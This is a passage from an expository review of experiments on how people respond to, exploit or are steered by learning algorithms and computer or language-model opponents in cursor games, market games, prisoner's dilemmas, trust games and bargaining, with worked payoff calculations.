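In the first pair, L rises from 1 to 1.1, the same increase of 0.1 that Chasnov and colleagues used in their simulation. At L = 1, a person who responds exactly settles at 0.2, and the machine's cost is 0.020. At L = 1.1, she settles at 0.228, and the machine's cost is 0.026. The cost rises by about 0.006 when L rises by 0.1, so the gradient is about 0.06. The machine multiplies the gradient by its step size of 2 and subtracts the result from the starting value of 1, so the new L is about 0.88. It repeats this with each new pair, and L moves towards 5/11.

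This machine tries a policy, waits for the person's response to settle, and only then measures the policy's cost. The machine in the second experiment relied instead on how the person had responded to an earlier policy. To let her response settle, this machine must change its policy more slowly than she adapts. *Deep mechanism design*, a discussion of using machine learning to set social and economic rules, warns that when planner and players adapt at similar speeds, the rules are always fitted to past behaviour and learning can become unstable.

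The participants moved most of the way to the machine's optimum. The published test statistics imply that the average cursor position went from about 0.17 in the first round to 0.04 in the last, while the machine's average cost fell from about 0.019 to 0.004. The final positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg point but not from zero.

The machine's average policy, L, fell from 1 to about 0.53 but did not reach the predicted 0.45, and it differed significantly from both values. The person's best response to L = 0.53 is about 0.03, close to where participants were. The remaining gap therefore seems to come mostly from the machine, whose steps shrink as it nears its optimum, rather than from people failing to respond to its policy.

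They could also see a reason to respond. With L at 5/11, a person who stayed at 0.2 would see a bar 8 per cent taller than the shortest available. In the second experiment, the difference for someone who ignored the final policy was 2.3 per cent.

It is less certain how close the average came to zero. According to the preprint, all these tests use twenty people, but the ratios of t to Cohen's d in the third experiment imply about ten observations, and the published P-values fit the smaller number. With ten observations, the 95 per cent interval for the final cursor position runs from about zero to 0.09. That easily excludes 0.2, so the machine clearly moved people, but it doesn't show that the average reached zero. The final position had a t-value of 2.1, which with twenty people would be right at the threshold for a significant difference from zero.

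Further versions of the experiment strengthen the evidence that the machine can steer people. In one, the machine began with L = 0, so its action stayed at zero whatever the person did. The person's best response is then −0.133, on the other side of the target, and participants still moved to the machine's optimum. In another version, with eighteen people, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine nine optima, each with both players' actions within 0.1 of zero. In the last three rounds, the middle half of participants' actions spanned the target. The method also worked when the person had a Cobb–Douglas cost.

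### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

The same tendency to best-respond can help the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, built a machine to find the lowest point of the person's cost. The machine observes only the two players' actions, not the cost itself.

Isa and colleagues' algorithm searches for the best pair of actions without estimating the person's cost function. They argue that such estimates can be hard to compute and sensitive to the data, and that more than one cost function may fit the same behaviour.

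In the simplest version, the person controls one number, h, and the machine controls another, m, and they share the cost h²/2 + m²/2. The cost is lowest at (0, 0), which the experimenters placed an eighth of the window's width from the centre of the screen. The machine keeps a running estimate of the best pair. Each round has two trials.

Suppose the guess is h = 0.2, m = 0.6. In one trial the machine holds still at 0.6. The person finds her best position, 0, which becomes the new guess for h. In the other trial the machine moves one for one with the cursor, starting from the old guess, so m = h + 0.4. She can now lower the machine's action by moving left, and it is worth accepting a somewhat worse position of her own to do so. She stops at h = −0.2, which puts the machine at 0.2, and that becomes the new guess for m. In the next round the guess for m falls to 0.1, and it halves every round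 after that.

The second trial is necessary because the first shows nothing about her preference for the machine's position, m. With this cost, her best position is 0 no matter where the machine holds still. In the second trial, the machine moves in response to her movements, so her choice shows which way she would like m to go.

The guess stops changing only when she picks the same position in both trials. If she is content there with the machine frozen, her cost is flat in the h direction. If she is also content there when the machine moves with her, the cost must be flat in the m direction too. A bowl-shaped cost is flat in both directions only at the bottom.

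This reasoning applies equally to the cost function in Chasnov and colleagues' game. If the guess starts at (0.2, 0.2) and the person responds exactly, it comes within 0.03 of her lowest point, (0.1, 0.7), after five rounds. Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which the algorithm converged with that cost, though they do not report the data. The theory therefore predicts four quite different outcomes for the same person with the same cost:

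| What the machine does | Predicted h | Predicted m | Person's cost | Cost to Chasnov and colleagues' machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the cursor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best-responds to its estimate of her policy | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its policy to lower its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Looks for her lowest cost | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In every row she finds the position with the shortest bar, so how well she does depends on what the designer has set the machine to minimise. She does best when it minimises her cost and worst when it minimises its own.

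Isa and colleagues tested the algorithm on eighty people in the one-number game, ten for each of eight starting guesses. Each of three larger games, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, had another twenty players. Everyone played ten rounds. The larger games needed three or five trials a round because the machine had to test more directions. Trials lasted ten seconds, or twenty-five when the person controlled two numbers, because participants found that harder. In all four games, the guesses moved quickly toward the lowest point and closely followed a simulation of someone who best-responds. The paper supports this with graphs but no statistical tests.

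The sample favours people who minimise well. Participants had to pass a check at the beginning, middle and end that looked like an ordinary trial. They passed if their average position over the last five seconds was within an eighth of the window's width of the best position, and anyone who failed five times was removed from the study. In the one-number game, a cursor left at a random position would pass about one attempt in four, so the check probably removed people who had misunderstood or given up more than those who were slightly imprecise. It still selected for the behaviour the algorithm depends on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the machine can find the optimum of a person who minimises the cost, but weak evidence of how many people minimise it.

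Isa and colleagues consider the prescribed cost the main limitation. They would like to test the algorithm next on walking with a powered exoskeleton, because people are known to minimise the energy they spend on walking, and researchers can measure that energy from the walker's breathing.

A machine that relies only on a person's actions will find the lowest point of whatever cost she is acting on, even if the designer had a different cost in mind. It also can't tell whether she has found her best position or stopped trying. The robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimates how much weight the person gives to staying on target, and that estimate fell quickly whenever the experimenters told participants to be passive. An estimated cost function may be hard to obtain, but it can show when a person's actions no longer indicate what she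 wants.

### Could the person resist?

The person in the third experiment responds optimally to each policy but not to the way the machine changes its policy. Her best move in one trial can lead the machine to adopt a policy that is worse for her in the next.

A person can resist the machine by keeping the cursor at 0.2 whatever it does. The machine's best action is then also 0.2, so its adjustments keep L near 1 instead of lowering it to 5/11. Her cost stays close to 0.080, while the cost of someone who best-responded in every trial would drift towards 0.096. By committing to 0.2, she becomes the leader and keeps the outcome of the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. She loses very little at first by staying there, because when L rises to 1.1, her best position is only 0.028 further right.

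She could do better still by misleading the machine. If she moves to 0.15 in the second trial of the first pair, instead of to her best position of 0.228, the machine's cost is 0.011, lower than the 0.020 in the first trial. The machine infers that a larger L lowers its cost, so it raises L to about 1.17 instead of lowering it to 0.88. Her move makes her bar 1.7 per cent taller for one trial, but in the next pair her lowest available cost under the machine's basic policy is 0.070 instead of 0.086. In other games, people learn to manipulate a machine's learning in this way.

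A designer who expected such tricks could build a machine that allows for them, but the person might then work out how that machine learns and find a way around it. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to an infinite regress, since a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at the same level, and the machine could then go a level higher. They did not observe this regress, and suggest that this may be because people and machines both have limited computing resources.

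The regress was unlikely to appear in this experiment. The experimenters fixed the machine's learning method in advance, so it could not move up a level. Nothing on the screen showed participants that trials came in pairs or that one trial affected the next, and their flat payment gave them no financial reason to find out. A participant who worked this out and kept the cursor at 0.2 would have been hard to identify, because her data would look like those of someone who was bad at keeping the bar small.

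## Do people learn to exploit a predictable computer opponent?

A participant in the cursor game could have gained by misleading the machine, but little in the experiment would have led her to try. Economists have studied the same opportunity in games where it is easier to spot, because players know they face a computer, see what it did in earlier rounds and try to score well over many rounds. They call it "strategic teaching" when a player accepts a worse result now to change how a learning opponent will play later.

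In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had more than 600 people each play a market game against one of five learning algorithms, without telling them which. The study appeared in *Economic Theory* in 2010, and the figures below come from the working paper.

### A market with two firms

The participant runs one firm and the computer runs the other. In each of 40 rounds, both choose how many units to make, without seeing the other's choice for that round. The price is 109 minus the total quantity, but never below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. As long as the price is above zero, a firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns

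(108 − q − r)q.

The best response is the quantity that makes this profit largest:

q = (108 − r)/2.

In the Nash equilibrium, both firms best-respond, and each makes 36 units and earns 1,296. Each would earn 1,458 if both made only 27, but either could then gain by making more.

One of the computers followed a rule that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed in 1838. In each round it plays the best response to the person's previous quantity. If she makes q units every round, the computer settles at (108 − q)/2 and her profit becomes

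(54 − q/2)q,

which is largest at q = 54. The computer then makes 27, she earns 1,458 and it earns 729. This is the Stackelberg outcome with her as leader, even though nobody gave her the first move. She leads because the computer reacts to her while she is free to ignore it.

She has to give up some profit at first. Suppose both firms are at 36 and she moves to 54 in round 11. The computer is still at 36 in that round, so her profit drops from 1,296 to 972. From round 12 she earns 1,458 in each round, and by the end of round 40 she has earned 4,374 points more than if she had stayed at 36.

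A second computer used fictitious play, best-responding to all of a person's past moves rather than just her last one. Against this computer, the same switch from 36 to 54 would be a mistake. One round at 54 after ten at 36 raises her average only to 37.6, so the computer hardly changes its choice. She would have to hold 54 for twenty rounds before her profit per round returned to 1,296, and by round 40 she would still be about 2,060 points behind where she would have been at 36. (These figures leave out random noise and the program's small starting weights.) Teaching the computer raises total profit only if it learns fast enough, so someone who stays at 36 may be the better planner.

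The trial-and-error computer changed its quantity by 4 each round, continuing in the same direction if its profit had risen and reversing if its profit had fallen. The reinforcement computer chose at random, but was more likely to pick quantities close to those that had earned well. The imitator copied the quantity of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. People in a pilot had guessed the rules too easily, so Dürsch and colleagues added noise to every rule except reinforcement, which was already random.

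### What the players did

Of the 681 first-time players, 50 played in a laboratory in Bonn and earned about ten euros for half an hour. The rest played online for a place on a public high-score table. All laboratory participants played a second game against the same computer, and online players could return as often as they liked.

| Computer's rule | People's average quantity, internet | Computer's, internet | People's average quantity, laboratory | Computer's, laboratory |
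|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 29.3 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

People made 48 units on average and the computers made 34. Both firms earn the same margin per unit, so the one that makes more earns more whenever the price covers the cost. People therefore earned much more than every computer except the imitator, and Dürsch and colleagues treat this gap as the main sign of exploitation.

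Earning more than the computer is only weak evidence of exploiting it, because a person can do so by overproducing, which lowers her own profit too. The Nash profit of 1,296 is a better benchmark. First-time players earned slightly less than that on average against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error computers, and less still against the reinforcement computer. They had reduced the computer's profit without increasing their own. Repeat players earned more than the Nash profit on average against the best-response and fictitious-play computers, but the internet players among them had chosen to come back and may have been unusually keen.

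To identify strategic teaching, Dürsch and colleagues counted a player as a leader if she made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Among first-time players, 19 per cent met this definition against the best-response computer. But so did 15 per cent against the imitator, where leading is ruinous, so many of these "leaders" probably just liked large quantities. Among repeat players, the share rose to 32 per cent against best response and from 14 to 25 per cent against trial and error, but fell to 11 per cent against the imitator. This change with experience is better evidence of strategic teaching, because a general taste for large quantities would not produce it.

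They also simulated a player who always knew the computer's next quantity, including its noise, and best-responded to it without regard for later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player when the computer used best response, trial and error, or reinforcement. A perfect best response earns the most possible in any single round, so a player can beat it over forty rounds only by changing what the computer does later. Luck also mattered against reinforcement. The top scorer in the experiment averaged 2,117 a round because the algorithm happened to get stuck at around 10 units.

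### Scoring a teacher round by round

One participant found something better than leading. Against the best-response computer, this player repeated a cycle of four quantities, with slight variations: 108, 70, 54, 42. The profits follow from the rules of the game, again leaving out noise:

| Participant makes | Computer makes | Participant's profit | Highest profit available in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
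| 108 | 33 | −108 | 1,406 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 2,916 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 1,980 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,640 |

Making 108 units collapses the price, and the computer's best response is to make nothing in the next round. The participant then has the market to herself and earns well for three rounds while the computer's output recovers. She averages 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for a steady leader. Dürsch and colleagues report that the best possible cycle is 108, 68, 54, 41, which averages 1,522, and the participant was within two units of it at every step. After two of the games, she left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

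This participant would rank among the worst players in the study on a round-by-round test for best responses. By that test, the cycle wastes about 466 points a round, nearly a quarter of what was available, and the most profitable step in the plan looks like a 1,514-point mistake. Someone who stayed at 36 against a computer at 36 would get a perfect score on the test but earn 224 fewer points a round than this participant.

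The test goes wrong because it treats the computer's later behaviour as fixed, when the person is choosing partly to change it. Her payoff is the total over forty rounds, so a choice that lowers her profit in one round can still raise her payoff. The cursor game had a similar problem, but in the market game the computer responds with a delay, so the apparent error comes before the reward. Dürsch and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on their own data and found that people could have earned substantially more in the current round by following a best-response rule. They warn that such a gap may only show that a player is giving up immediate profit on purpose.

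Allowing for long-run plans creates the opposite risk, because any poor choice can then be explained as an investment. An experimenter who programmed the opponent can guard against this by calculating the best plan for the whole game. The last round offers a simpler check because there are no later rounds to invest in. The most successful player against the best-response computer made 55 units in each of the 40 rounds. In round 40, the computer made about 27 units, so the player would have earned roughly 200 points more by dropping to 41. The player had found a good rule for leading the computer but kept following it in the last round, when it was no longer useful.

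### Why the imitator held out

If the person raises her output to 54 to make the imitating computer cut its own, she earns more than it does in that round, so it copies her. Both firms then produce 54, the price only just covers the cost, and neither earns anything. If she cuts her output to 27, the computer earns more than she does and stays at 54.

If the computer is producing 54 units or fewer, the human player can never get it to produce less, apart from noise. The smaller producer does better only when the price is below cost, which requires a total above 108 units. To reach that total, she would have to be the larger producer, and the computer would then keep its own, smaller quantity.

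A player's best plan against the imitator is never to produce more than it does. In the laboratory the imitator started at 40 units, so a player could have produced 34 and earned about 1,156 each round. People earned far less, on average less than half of what they earned against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error computers, and their profits fell as the game went on. They kept producing more than the imitator, and it kept raising its output to match. People failed to exploit it partly because its rule ratchets output upward and partly because they played badly. It was also the only opponent against which a simulated player that best-responded each round did considerably better than repeat players.

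Some people seem to have noticed: 1 per cent of first-time players began with five rounds at 30 units or fewer, compared with 16 per cent of repeat players. The imitator earned more than the people it faced, but its own profits were poor.

### Opponents that lean one way

In the market game, a person can change what the computer does next. An opponent with a fixed habit, such as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors, is predictable in a simpler way, because the person only has to notice the habit and exploit it.

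Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, measured how large a bias in a computer opponent's play must be before people learn to exploit it. In their game, two players, Row and Column, each choose Left or Right. Column pays Row one token if both choose Left, two if both choose Right and nothing otherwise. If Column chooses Left with probability p, Row earns p on average from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right. These averages are equal when p = 2/3, and in the Nash equilibrium both players choose Left two thirds of the time.

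In the experiment, 102 students, half in each role, each played 200 rounds against a program that chose Left with a fixed probability between 19 and 91 per cent. The instructions mentioned only a "decision maker", without saying that it was a computer. When the program's probability of choosing Left was more than about fifteen percentage points from two thirds, people on average moved substantially towards the best response and earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff.

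Below that threshold, the opponent's lean is hard to notice and exploiting it gains little. An opponent who plays the equilibrium exactly will often choose Left in anywhere from 57 to 76 of 100 rounds. If the opponent's true probability of Left is 75 per cent, a Row player who switches from the equilibrium mixture to always playing Left gains less than one cent a round. Because of this flatness problem, playing the equilibrium mixture against a slight lean is not evidence of a failure to optimise.

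People also varied widely around the average. All the Row players clearly favoured the best response once the program chose Left less than half the time, but all the Column players did so only when the figure fell below 35 per cent. The stakes probably explain some of that difference. On this side of the equilibrium, each point of deviation is worth half as much to Column as to Row, so the best response to 35 per cent gains Column about three cents a round, the same as Row gains at 51 per cent. But the stakes can't explain all of it, since Row players responded to a program that chose Left 83 per cent of the time for about half that amount.

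Shachat and Swarthout suggest that people also differ in how fast they discount old observations. In their model, the share of its weight that an observation keeps each round ranges from 0.46 to just over 1 across people. At 0.46, an observation from five rounds ago counts for about 2 per cent as much as one from the current round. A person who discounts this fast keeps revising her beliefs about the opponent even though its strategy stays the same.

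People can't exploit a program that plays the equilibrium exactly. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, found that only a minority of people played their own equilibrium strategy against such a program, while more of them chose the two actions about equally often in the zero-sum game. Doing so doesn't lower their average payoff, as with the macaques who kept playing the same hand.

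### Opponents that learn but barely react

People did less well against learning programs in the same game. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had pairs of people play each other for 23 rounds, then secretly replaced each person's opponent with a program. One program used reinforcement learning. The other used experience-weighted attraction, a rule that also uses what the unchosen action would have earned. Both chose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher scores.

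The programs were more sensitive than people to an opponent's bias towards one action, and they shifted towards the best response almost linearly as that bias grew. But the shifts were too small to raise their earnings. In a second game, even against one person who took the safe action every time, the reinforcement program chose its best response only about 70 per cent of the time.

People mostly played against these programs as they played against each other. In two of the six comparisons, the program earned significantly less than a human in the same role. Shachat and Swarthout attribute this mainly to the programs' cautious choices rather than to clever play by the people facing them. The contrast with the market game makes sense because a computer that always best-responds reacts fully and at once, so a player can see the effect of her last move. A program that shifts its probabilities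 a little at a time shows almost no reaction to any one move, and these players also did not know that a program had replaced their human opponent.

Earlier experiments with this type of game, which Shachat and Swarthout summarise, fit that explanation. People earned well above the equilibrium level against ordinary fictitious play, which always picks the action with the highest expected payoff and so tends to repeat the same action many times in a row. In one experiment, they earned even more when the program used only the last five rounds.

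### How general is the pattern?

*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019), published in a journal in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, reviews 90 experiments with computer players. March concludes that people often learn to exploit computers, even ones that adapt and that they know little about at the start. He also finds that people generally behave more selfishly and closer to the rational prediction when computers replace human opponents, which raises a separate question about motives. However, sophisticated trading programs have outperformed people in double auctions, where buyers and sellers continually post and accept offers.

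Comparisons across studies can't show exactly which features of an experiment produce good responses, because those features tend to occur together. In studies of exploitation, participants are usually told very little about the program but have a hundred rounds or more to learn. Studies that explain the program in full mostly use one that plays an equilibrium strategy, which leaves less to exploit. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

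Telling people how the computer plays helps when their mistakes come from misjudging their opponents. In one experimental asset market that March describes, mispricing fell by half when participants knew that all the other traders were computers playing the equilibrium strategy. The same change made little difference in several auction experiments, presumably because the difficulty lay in working out a good bid. In a set of simple coordination games, removing doubt about the opponent helped mainly people who scored high on cognitive ability. March warns experimenters that participants may take a description of the computer's strategy as a recommendation and copy it.

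Feedback and repetition seem to help as well. In the market game, players who could see only the previous round led the best-response computer a little less strongly than those who saw the full history, producing an average of 49 units instead of 52. Repeat players generally earned more than first-timers. Payment has a less obvious effect. Dürsch and colleagues found that paying people for their profits reduced average output from about 48 to 42 units, while moving them from home to the laboratory changed almost nothing. March also cites an experiment in which people played 75 practice rounds against a computer, followed by a surprise round for much higher stakes. Those who had practiced without pay did better in the surprise round. A possible reason is that people are more willing to try bad moves when the moves don't cost them money, and a person who never tries them can't find out how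 the computer reacts.

Newer learning programs may be harder to predict. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, including its effect on later rounds, whereas the five computers in the market game did not account for later rounds. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people did, particularly when cooperation was risky, and often used different strategies to sustain cooperation and punish defection. Someone who wants to teach such a program therefore can't assume that it will react to a provocation as a person or Cournot's rule would.

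## Do people pursue something other than their assigned payoff?

If people behave more selfishly towards computers than towards other people, as March found, at least some of them must care about more than the payoff an experimenter assigns. That makes it hard to tell when a response is poor. Suppose a machine offers someone £4 out of £10 and she refuses. Refusing makes sense if she thinks it more likely than not that the machine will then offer her £8. It also makes sense if she expects no further offer but would rather give up £4 than let the machine get £6. The refusal could also be a mistake, such as misreading the screen.

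An experimenter who records only the refusal can't tell these explanations apart, which economists call an identification problem. Several experiments with computer players try, with varying success, to separate motives from beliefs, for example by changing who receives the machine's earnings.

### Refusing a profitable but unequal deal

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had sixty biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students knew neither how long the game would last nor that their opponent was a program. The payoffs for each round, in euro cents with the student's first, were:

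| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Student defects** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each program cooperated with a probability that depended on what both players had done in the previous round. William Press and Freeman Dyson had proved in 2012 that a player can choose these probabilities to enforce a linear relation between the two players' average incomes. Two of the programs did this to extort and two to be generous. Against the stronger extortionate program, the student's average income above 10 cents a round is one third of the program's, so she can raise her own income only by raising the program's three times as much.

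To see what cooperation is worth, suppose she cooperates in every round. This program then cooperates with probability 0.692 if it cooperated in the last round and 0.538 if it defected. Call the long-run share of rounds in which it cooperates x. Then

x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), so x = 0.636,

and she earns 0.636 × 30, or 19.1 cents a round. If she never cooperates, neither does the program, and she earns 10. The same method gives the other entries here, all in cents per round over a long game:

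| How often the student cooperates | Her income, strong extortion | Program's income | Her income, strong generosity | Program's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 19.1 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Half the time, at random | 15.2 | 25.6 | 26.9 | 20.6 |
| Never | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

A player who cares only about money should always cooperate with either program. Her incentive is slightly stronger against the extortionate program, where never cooperating costs her 9.1 cents a round, compared with 7.7 cents against the generous one.

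The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14 per cent of those facing extortion cooperated every time, and a third never cooperated. Those who met the stronger extortionate program earned about €7.65 on top of their show-up fee, when full cooperation would have earned them about €11. But each drop of ten percentage points in cooperation cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the student only 1.1 cents. As a result, the extortionate programs earned more than the people they faced but less than the generous programs did.

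Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment of an unfair partner. They argue against the explanation that students lacked time to find the best strategy, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. The incentives were similar, but the benefit of cooperating was harder to learn against the extortionate programs. The strong generous program always cooperates after a student cooperates, so she soon sees that cooperating works. The strong extortionate program does so only 54 to 69 per cent of the time. It also never cooperates after mutual defection, so a student trying to escape that state has to earn nothing for a round before anything improves. Some students may have given up on cooperation because it seemed not to work.

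They may also have been trying to teach their opponent, since people who think they are playing another person can reasonably hope that refusing an unfair deal will bring a better one. This may not work even against people. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which a €10 bonus encouraged human players to extort. Their partners, who couldn't have known how the extortioners would respond, also withheld cooperation at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

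### Knowing that the opponent is a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program. To vary how long the students had to learn, they set the game at either at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. They told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and the rest only that it was fixed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, a student could average at most 1.907 points per round against the strong extortionate program.

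Cooperation with the extortioner rose over time only among students who both played the long game and had the information. They cooperated in 56 per cent of their first hundred rounds and 76 per cent of their last hundred, and over the whole game they cooperated about as much as students facing the generous program. Students who played the long game without the information cooperated less as it went on. Both groups played 500 rounds against the same program, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation.

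It is less clear what the information changed. A student who learns that she faces a program may stop caring whether the split is fair, and she may also stop hoping that the opponent will give in, since a fixed program won't. Either change would favour cooperation. One could separate them by telling her that the opponent is a person who must follow a fixed rule and will keep the winnings. Fairness would then still matter, but she would have no hope of teaching the opponent to play differently. Wang and colleagues ask how people would play against such an opponent but leave the question open.

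### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Knowing that the other player is a machine can also make people less cooperative. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people recruited online played one-shot games against a person or an AI agent. The most informative experiment used the Trust game. The first player can either end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for herself and none for her partner. Each point was worth two US cents.

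The second player chooses after her partner has cooperated, so she doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. Taking the 100 points earns her the most money, whether the partner is a human or an AI. Yet 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split with a human partner, compared with 34 per cent with an AI partner. People had expected both kinds of partner to cooperate about equally often (79 and 83 per cent), which counts against the idea that they treat machines badly because they distrust them.

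In two games where players chose simultaneously, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent of people cooperated with a human and 36 per cent with an AI. In Chicken, where mutual defection leaves both players with nothing, the figures were 69 and 56 per cent.

Karpus and colleagues found little evidence that people defect more against AI because they enjoy beating a machine. They used the Stag Hunt, in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but cuts her own payoff from 100 to 50. People who mainly wanted to win should have defected more against the AI, but cooperation was 86 per cent with humans and 80 per cent with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another game, people could exploit a partner who had just taken a risk for their benefit and had nothing extra to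 gain from it. When the partner was human, 43 per cent reciprocated, compared with 22 per cent when it was an AI, and those who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a human.

Judged by the assigned payoff, people responded better to the machine than to other people, because they gave up less money. But the 75 per cent who shared with a human knew exactly what each choice would bring, so it would be odd to call them bad at optimising. They cared about the other person, or about behaving decently, and the assigned payoff didn't include that.

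### Choosing zero against language models

In the games so far, players' other motives conflict with making the most money, but choices in the beauty contest depend mostly on beliefs about what others will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students choose a number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3, and ties split the prize. If everyone reasons that the others will aim below the average, and that the others know this too, the choices fall to the Nash equilibrium, in which all three choose zero.

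Each student played once against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2). The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The number of students choosing zero rose from three (4.2 per cent) to eleven (15.3 per cent). Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to zero, and four said the models would cooperate so that everyone shared the prize.

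The order of play weakens the comparison, because everyone played against humans first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the one session in which this version of the human game came before the other contests, the gap between the averages shrank to about four points and was no longer significant, though zeros were still three times as common against the models.

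Was zero a best response? Both models had in fact chosen 50. If a student chooses x, the target is

(2/3) × (50 + 50 + x)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9.

If a player chooses 0, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from her number and 27.8 away from the models' 50, so she wins the whole £3. She would also win with any other whole number below 50, because the target would still be closer to her number than to theirs. Zero was therefore one of fifty best responses, and people who chose it because it seemed clever did no better than someone who picked 37 arbitrarily.

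People who chose zero because they expected both models to choose zero were wrong about the models, but their choice was optimal given that belief. Against two zeros, choosing zero wins a third of the prize and anything higher wins nothing. By luck, zero was also optimal against what the models actually chose. It would have lost if one model had chosen 50 and the other 20, because the target would have been 15.6 and the model at 20 would have won.

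Mistaken beliefs can also lower people's payoffs. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi built a repeated competitive game in which one player's largest possible payoff came from the action she should use least in equilibrium. People in that role chose the action too often and usually scored less than their opponents. The pattern was much the same against people and against learning algorithms. Players whose choices suggested that they were tracking how their own moves affected the opponent stayed closer to equilibrium. People seem to have pursued the large payoff without thinking enough about the fact that their opponent could see it too, so fairness or spite isn't needed to explain the result.

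### When the machine's earnings may go to someone

In Fu, Hanaki and Wang's *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points, with up to three offers in each round. One group bargained with other people and another with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. A third group also faced GPT-5.4, but the model's earnings could go to another participant.

Each rejection multiplied the value of a player's eventual share by 0.6 for the player who made the opening offer and by 0.4 for the responder. If both care only about their own points, one can work backwards to find the best opening offer. In the third stage, the opener can keep all 100 points, which are worth 36 to her after two delays. In the second stage, the responder must therefore offer her 60, which is also worth 36 after one delay. He keeps 40, worth 16 to him, so an opening offer of 16 should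 be enough.

Almost nobody offered as little as 16 points. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the model. The amount above 16 should not all be attributed to generosity, because someone who offered the model 38 may have judged fairly well what it would accept. GPT-5.4 rejected 17 per cent of the offers below 50 that it received from the second group, and each time its own counteroffer would have left it with less than it had rejected.

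The responders' choices are easier to interpret. GPT-5.4's first offer was almost always 40 points. A responder who rejects 40 can never do better in that round, since even the full 100 points are worth only 40 to him after one delay. Rejecting couldn't lead to better offers in later rounds either, because the model kept no memory between rounds. Yet people in the second group rejected 18 of the 129 offers below 50, and at least 17 of the rejected offers were for exactly 40. They seem to have given up money because they disliked the split, or else they didn't work out what delay would cost.

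People rejected far fewer low offers when the model's points might matter to a person. Acceptance of offers below 50 rose from 86.0 per cent to 97.6 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent among people bargaining with humans. In the third group, there was an even chance that a participant's pay would come from what an AI agent had earned in the same role against somebody else. Her own points counted only half the time, so she could expect to lose less by rejecting an offer. Selfishness therefore can't easily explain why she rejected less, and concern for whoever might receive the model's points explains it better.

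That concern did not show up in the opening offers, which averaged 38.3. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first mover's strong position may have masked it. They told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, but never told them directly that their choices could affect someone else's pay. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it hadn't influenced them much. The significance test for the acceptance rates treats every decision as independent, although the 26 people in each group made about five decisions each, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

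Telling people that a machine earns money for an organisation may not stop them from exploiting it. In one of Karpus and colleagues' follow-up experiments, the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. People may care less about an anonymous institution than about another participant in the same room.

### Talking to the machine first

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 234 participants. Most of them knowingly played against GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned nothing.

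People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without conversation and in 84 per cent when they could chat with the model before each game. Chatting before every round raised the figure by less than one further percentage point. The model's behaviour hardly changed. With or without conversation, it cooperated in the first round of about 90 per cent of games or more, then mostly copied the person's previous move.

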